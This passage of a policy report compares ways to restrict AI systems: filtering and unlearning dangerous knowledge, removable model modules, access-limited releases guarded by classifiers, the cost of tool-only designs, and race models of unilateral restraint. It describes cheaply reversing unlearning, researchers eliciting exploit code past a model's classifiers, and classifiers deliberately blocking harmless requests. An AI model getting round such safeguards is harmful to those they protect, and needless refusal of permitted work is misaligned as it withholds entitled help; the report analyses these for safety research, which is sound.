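| Pace | Gradual, perhaps sixfold a year, with occasional jumps | Sudden at each release, months behind closed models | One small change at a time |
| Visibility | Good for published methods, poor for secret ones | Good for the release, poor for what owners do afterwards | Good for the company running the system, poor for outsiders |
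| Reversibility | Almost none, though regulators can lower the cap | Almost none | Easy on a company's own servers, almost none for private copies |

Barnett's 2026 paper rates both continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. People cannot unlearn a training method or recall a file that others have copied. Regulators can respond to a better method by tightening the cap, though this increasingly hinders ordinary research, but no rule change can restore control over a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

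Limits on an AI's permissions are technically the easiest restrictions to restore, since a company can withdraw a tool in minutes, but dependence on the AI is an obstacle. Barnett rates society's reliance on AI as difficult to reverse, and a business that has handed its bookings or accounts to an agent will resist losing it.

Gradual losses are also harder to detect early than their slowness suggests. Ho and colleagues tested whether they could use their capability scores to detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months, but raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. A regulator who tightened the cap at every alarm would often do so unnecessarily, but waiting for certainty would mean acting late.

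Barnett points out that nobody knows how much efficiency, or how many untracked chips, would be too much, and so recommends acting early. That advice is easiest to follow for published weights, because a government can intervene before the decision to publish them. Training methods improve without any single decision of that kind, so a cap would need a schedule of cuts from the start, which regulators would revise as new estimates of efficiency came in.

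## Whether dangerous capabilities can be removed without losing useful ones

A selective cap is a capability limit that forbids a few dangerous abilities and lets the rest grow. It appeals partly because a developer can control what a model learns before publishing it, but not which tools people connect to it afterward. A model might tutor medical students and write software without having learned how to make a virus more infectious. People would give up far less than under a general pause, and no prompt could draw out information the model had never learned.

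A dangerous ability is hard to remove when it is entangled with a useful one, meaning that the two share so much that removing the first damages the second. Sometimes they are the same skill. Fixing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, and much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine also helps someone make a pathogen. In other cases the tasks differ but draw on the same general reasoning, as with planning a vaccination campaign and planning an attack. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, warn that where the overlap is large, clean separation may be impossible by any method.

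### Filtering the training text

The most direct approach is to keep dangerous texts out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

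The filtered models also resisted further training on the missing subject for up to 300 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. This is still a small obstacle in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to undo the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien's group expects good training text to be harder to get than computing power, and notes that the makers of the biology test spent over $200,000 on their questions and datasets.

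A model trained on filtered data can still use information it reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. A search tool could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge, although a person with the same tool could find the passage too.

Removing whole documents is also crude, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth.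 The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a much larger model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from the small amount of it in English web pages.

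### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights to damage the target knowledge. A common method, RMU, scrambles the network's internal signals on dangerous text while keeping them steady on other text. This takes much less compute than training a new model, and the immediate effect is large.

But the dangerous knowledge returns quickly. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to models learning to suppress the knowledge without erasing it. Even harmless training can undo the suppression, according to research reviewed in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). O'Brien's group saw this happen with a related method after further training on Wikipedia text, while its models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. A company that fine-tuned an "unlearned" model on its own documents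 could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the suppression into pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They compared this method with others in models of about a billion parameters. The table shows how much each method raised the model's loss on correct exam answers compared with an unfiltered model (a higher loss means worse performance). The last column shows how much medical text each model then needed to be trained on to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered one.

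| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million tokens |

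Unlearning did the most immediate damage to the model's ability in medicine but was nearly as easy to reverse as filtering alone. Suppression during training took about 20 times as much text to reverse as filtering, but that was still only two million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the pretraining text. The table also shows roughly how entangled medicine is with other subjects. Every method that damaged medicine also damaged biology, by a seventh to a third as much, while other subjects hardly changed.

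### Models with removable parts

Some developers may want to keep a dangerous ability for trusted users. Roland and colleagues add a small block to the network for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, a text about virology always updated the virology block but updated the shared network only half the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collected in the block, which the developer could switch off. In models of up to five billion parameters, the method came close to matching models trained separately on filtered data. One training run could replace five, and a vaccine laboratory could use the virology block while the public used the model without it.

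Removable blocks also work better than ordinary filtering when labels are missing. When the researchers labelled only half of the training text, ordinary filtering let so much through that the model did as well on the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training. With removable blocks, it did only as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through. A developer could compensate for doubtful labels by filtering more widely, but that removes more useful knowledge. The strict filter in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), for instance, removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology.

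Cybersecurity was another subject that Roland's group separated, but the result is only weak evidence about hacking ability. The researchers measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity papers, and a model might still learn to find security flaws from the ordinary code left in its training data.

### Narrow models

Training a model on a single domain is the most extreme selective cap. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot write a persuasive letter or plan a burglary. Someone would first have to teach it language, which is close to training a new model. Any danger it poses lies within its own field, so developers of biological models already leave out some data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins.

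Maiwald and colleagues tested such exclusions by training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral data. One task was to predict the effects of mutations. As the models grew, those without viral data improved 99% as much as the others on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones, which is a fairly clean separation. Further training on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, though performance on other proteins fell slightly. Most of the relevant data are public, so they are easier to collect than the text that O'Brien's group removed would be. Maiwald's group concludes that governments or developers may also have to control access to the models or the data.

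A narrow model can also become part of a more general system. In its June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had matched or beaten skilled people at designing proteins when it had specialised software and no human help. It chose where on a target the new protein should bind, selected and ran the design tools, and recovered from failures. The specialised tools could not do this planning themselves. A regulator who approved each tool as harmlessly narrow would have missed what a general model could do with them.

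### Whether dangerous ability rises with general ability

A selective cap can do little if danger rises with general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested this for an earlier generation of models by combining ordinary benchmarks into one capability score and comparing it with scores on safety tests. Safety scores for weaponisation risk fell as capability rose, so the more capable models tended to know more that could help someone make a weapon. But those models had mostly learned from similar text, and the filtering experiments show that developers can break this link for biological knowledge, at least in small models.

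Hacking ability is harder to remove from Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose hacking ability jumped along with its other abilities. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates, from an index of many benchmarks, that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and independent work, not security tasks. If so, Anthropic could not have left out the hacking skills without giving up much of what made the model useful.

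In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) suspects that Anthropic trained the model specifically for hacking tasks. If so, a developer could omit that training and keep most of the general improvement. Training records would settle this, but outsiders do not have them. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. That result fits the view that hacking skills come with general progress, although OpenAI may have trained for them too.

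Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although the company had not explicitly trained them for the task. General reasoning can therefore make up for some missing specialised training. The result does not show how well such a model would do if its developers had also removed virology from its pretraining text.

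### Anthropic's restricted releases

Anthropic's 2026 releases limited access to dangerous abilities without removing them. In April the company gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could repair important software before attackers had comparable tools. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) supported the decision because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

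On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and send them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, according to Anthropic's system card, while Mythos 5 does far better than both.

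The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but many of those sessions were harmless. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, a 5% rate would mean interrupting about 500 sessions for each malicious one, even if the classifiers caught every malicious session. Anthropic accepted harmless interruptions deliberately. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to miss fewer dangerous ones. At first, the margin for biology and chemistry was so wide that most requests in those fields went to the weaker model.

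Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company argued that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. The disagreement was about how to treat a capability that is both useful and dangerous, since the same list of flaws can help a defender or an attacker.

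The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic later relaxed its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session from September. By then, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models had said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

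Limiting access works better than removal for entangled skills, because the developer can give an ability to a power company's security team and withhold it from a stranger. The developer can also correct a badly placed limit within weeks, whereas correcting a filtering mistake requires a new training run. But limiting access is a form of affordance restriction, so the ability remains in the weights, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. The safeguards would also do little to stop a model that has harmful goals of its own, since selected defenders use it with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

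### Which abilities can be separated

Specialised biological knowledge looks like the best candidate for a selective cap. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts because they appear in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against tendencies such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. Capping a model's knowledge of virology would also remove some useful biology, and the cap would need to be combined with controls on data and search tools. Trusted researchers could still use a model that keeps this knowledge.

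Removing only the dangerous capabilities looks much less promising in software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defence. A developer could choose not to train a model specifically to write exploits, but defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Any model that understands code well enough to repair it will also understand many of the ways it can fail.

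Removing a small set of documents from the training data would not remove a model's ability to plan, because stories, histories, manuals and emails all show people pursuing goals. Agents also need to plan to be useful for long tasks, so limiting how far ahead they can plan restricts useful plans as well as dangerous ones.

Persuasive ability also seems hard to remove without losing useful abilities. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depends partly on factual claims, and a good teacher or adviser needs the same command of facts. Developers can limit whom a model talks to and for how long, but removing its ability to argue convincingly for false claims would probably also impair its ability to argue for true ones.

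## What each strategy costs in usefulness

Restrictions make AI systems less useful. For example, a filter that removes useful biology along with knowledge of viruses makes a model less valuable. Compared with an unrestricted system, a restricted one may deliver benefits later or be unable to do some tasks. People may also have to check or do work that the unrestricted system could have done alone, and the same answer may take more computing. A pause mainly delays benefits. Confinement and goal removal mainly rule out tasks and add human work, and LawZero's design would also need extra computing.

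### What a delay costs

In the *Engineering the future* chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that if AGI has some enormous benefit that lesser systems cannot supply, people can still get it later, once they know how to build AGI safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. Aguirre adds that almost everyone would still share in the benefit. That is roughly right for a ten-year wait, since about 60 million people die each year, and 600 million deaths would be about 7% of the world's population. AI would have saved only some of those people, but they could never benefit from it later.

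A simple model shows how much safety a delay has to buy. Suppose that a year with today's AI is worth 1 unit and a year with advanced AI is worth *m*. Advanced AI arrives now, or after a pause of *D* years. When it arrives, it causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, and nothing after a catastrophe has any value. The pause lowers that probability by *r*. Over a period of *N* years, the expected value is

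(1 − *p*) × *m* × *N* without the pause, and

*D* + (1 − *p* + *r*) × *m* × (*N* − *D*) with it.

The two are equal when

*r* = *D* × (1 − *p* − 1/*m*) ÷ (*N* − *D*).

For a pause of ten years, this gives:

| Risk without a pause | Value of a year with advanced AI | Reduction needed, counting 50 years | Reduction needed, counting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 10 percentage points | 0.4 points |
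| 10% | 10 | 20 points, which is impossible | 0.8 points |
| 30% | 2 | 5 points | 0.2 points |
| 30% | 10 | 15 points | 0.6 points |

Whether a pause is justified depends mostly on how far ahead one counts. Someone who cares about future generations should accept a ten-year pause that removes less than one percentage point of risk. For someone who counts only the next 50 years, roughly the remaining life of a young adult, the same pause would need to eliminate a 10% risk entirely. A two-year pause is much easier to justify over 50 years, because in the first row it would need to remove only 1.7 points. The decades-long pause that Scher and colleagues have in mind is hard to justify over 50 years unless the risk is very high.

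The model assumes that a pause creates no new dangers, such as a jump in capability when it ends. It also assumes that life does not improve during the pause, which is probably too pessimistic because people would keep finding uses for the AI they already had. If those uses raised the value of a year from 1 to 1.5, the risk reduction needed in the first row would fall from 10 points to 3.75. At 1.9, the pause would be worthwhile even if it did not reduce the risk, because advanced AI would then offer a gain of about 5% with a 10% chance of losing everything. How much people lose by pausing therefore depends heavily on how useful restricted systems can be, which researchers were debating long before anyone proposed a FLOP ceiling.

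### The tool-AI debate

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the organisation now called MIRI for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Its main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky argued that any program that calculates the best action as a separate step can display the action instead of carrying it out. In his view, a general AI built this way could be "extraordinarily useful" and much safer than an agent, and could help people work out how to build a safe agent.

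This kind of tool searches for the action that best serves a goal its user supplies, so it is not quite a goalless predictor. It works like the delivery program described earlier, but without the step that switches carriers. It seems to lose little usefulness, because the user gets the same plan and only has to carry it out.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012), a researcher at the institute, argued that Karnofsky had overestimated what human approval achieves. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. They would spend time approving plans they had to take on trust. Asking for plans that people can understand might not help, because designers would have to define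 a good explanation mathematically. If they scored explanations by their results, a false one that led the user to do the right thing might score highest.

This objection is strongest for plans that nobody can test in parts. A laboratory can make a small amount of the protein and see how it folds, which takes time but doesn't require trust in the planner. Nobody can run a similar trial of a plan to reform a country's banks.

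Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human approval. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. In most such cases, consulting a human would take too much time or add too little. These examples show that approval is impractical for small, rapid decisions, but they are much weaker evidence against requiring it for large, infrequent ones, where a few minutes of human attention is a small burden compared with what is at stake.

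The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for a person. Branwen also argued that agents are more intelligent, because a system that learns to choose actions can also learn to choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to consult a database. If Branwen is right, removing agency makes a system worse even at answering questions.

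Later results partly support the claim about intelligence. Training with rewards made OpenAI's o3 more capable than GPT-4o, although the two predicted text about equally well. However, solving a mathematics problem to earn a reward doesn't require a bank account or a plan lasting months. The gain shows that a system benefits from learning to direct its own reasoning, but it doesn't show that the system has to pursue goals in the outside world.

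Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, disputed the economic advantage of a single general agent. People value AI for services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. A collection of specialised systems could therefore do everything people want done, including developing new services. Developers could test each system separately, and competing systems could check each other's work. Drexler argued that a general agent that rewrites itself would be harder to build and would offer no compelling extra value.

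Drexler's services would include agents with stable, limited abilities, so the argument supports limiting each agent's field and permissions more than it supports removing goals completely. Drexler also conceded that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that the services would make dangerous agents easier to build. Somebody would probably build one unless others prevented it.

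Aguirre defines tools even more broadly when claiming that they can supply almost everything people want. The definition includes narrow systems that outperform people, general systems that only answer questions, and combinations of components under human control. To speed up medicine, society could give these tools to its existing biologists and chemists instead of building what Aguirre calls a million digital geniuses. This argument is convincing where experts have plenty of ideas and need help with calculation or prediction, but less so where progress depends on how many people can work on a problem, because tools make each expert more productive but agents can also add to the workforce.

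### Designing experiments without an agent

Bengio's group argues that a system can help scientists decide what to investigate next without being an agent, because it can suggest good experiments using only its estimates of probability. Scientist AI would start with several theories, each assigned a probability based on the evidence so far. For each possible experiment, it would predict the results under every theory and calculate how much running the experiment should reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct.

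Suppose that two theories of a disease are equally likely. A blood test would come back positive 90% of the time under one theory and 10% of the time under the other. The expected information from the test, in bits, is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53.

A second test, with chances of 60% and 40%, would provide only about 0.03 bits. The first test is therefore about 18 times as informative, and the calculation doesn't require the system to care which theory is true.

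There are far too many possible experiments to score them all in this way. Bengio's group would train a separate network to propose experiments, favoring informative ones. The training could use simulated results. The system would pick a theory, predict what a proposed experiment would show if that theory were true, and work out how informative that result would be. A guardrail would reject dangerous proposals, and people would run the experiments they approved.

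This approach could preserve much of an agent's value in fields where laboratory work is slow. If a trial takes six months, an afternoon spent reviewing its design adds little delay. More of the agent's value would be lost in a laboratory where robots could run thousands of tests a day. People would also have to choose the questions, because an experiment can be highly informative about something nobody needs to know.

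The design would also use more computing. If the Predictor averaged over 20 sets of five intermediate statements for a difficult question, it would make at least 100 estimates instead of one, and the guardrail would require further estimates. The safety argument also doesn't guarantee a useful product. Bengio and colleagues note that competitive performance depends on separate assumptions about how well the Predictor approximates its target.

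### What people use agents for

The spread of personal agents in 2026 is evidence that people want AI to do more than give advice. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on what the user lets them access. On 2 December the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a rival agent that Meta launched in August.

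These numbers measure interest but not how much value people get, since someone can open an account and rarely use it. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* better show what agency adds. A Dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or watch several websites for apartments within a budget. It might see that a television its owner recently bought is now $300 cheaper, read the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the owner approves.

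Most of the work in these examples is noticing and comparing, which a tool could do if someone asked at the right moment. The agent's main advantage is that it remembers what its owner bought and keeps looking without being asked. LawZero's Predictor could do this only if a program questioned it every morning, and the two together would be a simple agent.

Letting an AI carry out the final action seems to add less usefulness, because people can approve the action quickly. 凤凰网's *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (2026) explains that users of OpenAI's personal assistant Dots check the item, total and card for each payment, then confirm with their face or a fingerprint. The payment network issues substitute card details, so the assistant never receives the real number. OpenAI sells the product with both of these affordance restrictions in place.

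Such checks are worth the trouble because current agents make many mistakes. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, each involving messy files and conflicting sources of information. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of attempts across all models failed at least one safety check.

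If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, a 30-second check costs 25 cents. If 15.7% of an agent's purchases were faulty and the user caught every fault, checking would be worthwhile whenever the average fault cost more than about $1.60. The true break-even figure would vary, since some of the test tasks contained planted malicious instructions and users would miss some faults. But for most purchases, approval currently costs less than the errors it could prevent. If the fault rate fell to one in 1,000, the average fault would have to cost at least $250 to justify checking, and users would have good reason to stop checking small purchases.

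Running an agent also takes a lot of computing. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for limiting the first release of Dots. The company now sends many of the tasks to cheaper models. OpenAI estimates that one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, according to Forlini. Matching each task to a suitable model looks a little like Drexler's collection of services, but the models are general rather than specialised, and customers buy a single assistant that takes on continuing responsibilities.

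A company can lose more from a restriction than its users do. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). If regulators allowed Muse only to recommend products, shoppers would have to press a few more buttons, but Meta might lose a source of income. The profit from an agent is therefore a poor measure of what society would lose by restricting it.

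### Mathematics as a test

In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that their proof shows the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and that a computer has checked the proof. The agents worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work.

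Human approval of every step would have made this impossible. If each agent had proposed one step an hour and a mathematician had taken five minutes to review each one, the reviews would have taken about 73,000 hours, or 37 working years. The result supports Branwen's economic argument and counts against Aguirre's preference for giving tools to existing experts, at least for problems that benefit from a very large search.

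But the agents needed few affordances to produce a proof. A mathematical search needs computers, a library of known results and a program that checks proofs. It doesn't need money, email accounts or control of machinery. People can also use the proof without trusting the agents, if they confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve. Strict limits on what a system can do in the outside world should therefore make it only slightly less useful for mathematics.

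Goal removal might reduce usefulness more than affordance restriction. A group of agents can divide a problem into parts, abandon failed approaches and decide where to look next. In LawZero's design, separate software would have to do that work, and nobody can tell without experiments whether it would find a proof as quickly. A capability cap could reduce usefulness the most. If the cap had kept models much less capable than those that solved the problem, better tools or more agents might not have made up the difference.

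### Which fields need agency or wide affordances

Other fields differ from mathematics in how much they depend on a system that pursues goals and how much access it needs:

| Field | Needs agency? | Needs wide affordances? | Main cost of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis and forecasting | No | No | A person has to read and use the answer |
| Choosing scientific experiments | Little | No | People choose the questions and run the tests |
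| Mathematics | Probably, for large searches | No | Slower searches without agents |
| Blocking fraudulent payments | No | Yes, across many accounts | Delays if a person reviews every payment |
| Driving | Yes, within one field | No, only control of the car | A person cannot approve each movement |
| Personal assistance | Yes | Yes, including accounts and messages | Less initiative and more approvals |
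| Running a business | Yes, over long periods | Yes | People keep making most decisions |

A fraud detection classifier is unusual because it can have great power without pursuing any long-term aim. It needs permission to stop payments from millions of accounts, but it can assess each payment separately. It would therefore lose almost no usefulness without long-term goals, but a lot without its permissions.

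Goal removal and affordance restriction reduce usefulness least when an AI produces information that people can check, or when the work is slow enough for people to make the decisions. They reduce it most in long projects that involve many people and accounts, where much of an agent's value comes from acting without being asked. Such projects also give an agent the time and access it would need to cause serious harm, so the restrictions that reduce usefulness most are often the ones that matter most for safety.

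## Adopting restrictions alone or by agreement

A developer that adopts a restriction alone bears all of its disadvantages, while a rival that refuses it can move ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem as a race between development teams.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e*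 = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none could do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose that every team chooses *s*, and one of them then cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

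*s* = *µ* ÷ (*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger *µ* means more safety, because differences in ability then matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

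| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win against many others. With *µ* = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

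AI companies publish test scores, so the last column probably fits them best. There, the leader's safety level rises with its lead over the second team, *Δ*, and equals *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The harmful knowledge in the model is about capability, so the finding about knowledge doesn't count against inspections of precautions, which could help teams keep an agreement to be safer than the equilibrium.

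The model leaves out the possibility that a losing team causes a disaster. It also has each team choose its safety level once, although real companies can respond to each other for years.

### When restraint pays

Suppose two equally able developers, A and B, must each decide whether to adopt a single restriction that would cut the winner's risk of disaster from 25% to 5%. If both adopt it, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one adopts it, that developer's chance falls to 20%.

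With enmity of 1, A gets 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 by restricting itself alone, and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 if only B restricts itself. The table gives the expected value to A in each case:

| Enmity | Both restrict | Neither restricts | Only A restricts | Only B restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.903 | 0.713 | 0.730 | 0.771 |
| 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.563 | 0.490 | 0.695 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.190 | 0.600 |

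When enmity is 0.1, A should adopt the restriction whatever B does. At 0.5, A should adopt it only if B does, so a promise that each can verify would be enough to keep both to the restriction. At 1, A always does better by refusing. B reasons the same way, so both refuse and get 0.375 each, when they would get 0.475 each if both adopted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need a penalty of more than 0.125 for cheating. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 0.25, a quarter of the value of success.

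The loss of speed matters as much as the enmity. Even at an enmity of 1, A should restrict itself alone if its chance of winning stays above 0.375 ÷ 0.95, or about 39%. Restrictions that slow A only slightly can therefore be worth adopting under competition, even without an agreement.

### What each strategy costs a lone developer

A complete pause puts a party that adopts it alone at a greater disadvantage than any other restriction. If A stops, B wins, and the risk of disaster is still 25%. With enmity at 0.5, A's expected value falls from 0.563 to 0.375. In this example, stopping alone never benefits A unless it changes B's behaviour. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a June 2026 essay. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation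 that is missing.

A developer may also think that it is safer than its rivals. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. By its own estimates, stopping while a rival continues would make a good outcome less likely. If two rivals each think they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, but as Felstead points out, each may keep going because of that belief.

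A company that alone limits what its AI system may do loses customers more than it loses development speed. Anthropic's classifiers, which sent some requests to a weaker model, gave some users a reason to rely less on Claude. Lost revenue slows research only indirectly, and customers may welcome some limits, such as having to confirm each payment. But limits on how a company uses AI in its own research directly affect the pace of development.

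LawZero's plan avoids much of this problem, since a non-agentic system can be useful without winning the race. Its developer can supply it as a guardrail for other companies' agents, but those companies still need a reason to install it. If the guardrail cut the risk of disaster in the example from 25% to 15%, a developer with enmity of 1 would adopt it alone only if the developer's chance of winning stayed above 0.375 ÷ 0.85, or about 44%. A slow or expensive guardrail might reduce that chance too much. The plan also doesn't stop anyone from building agents without a guardrail.

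### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a classic prisoner's dilemma.

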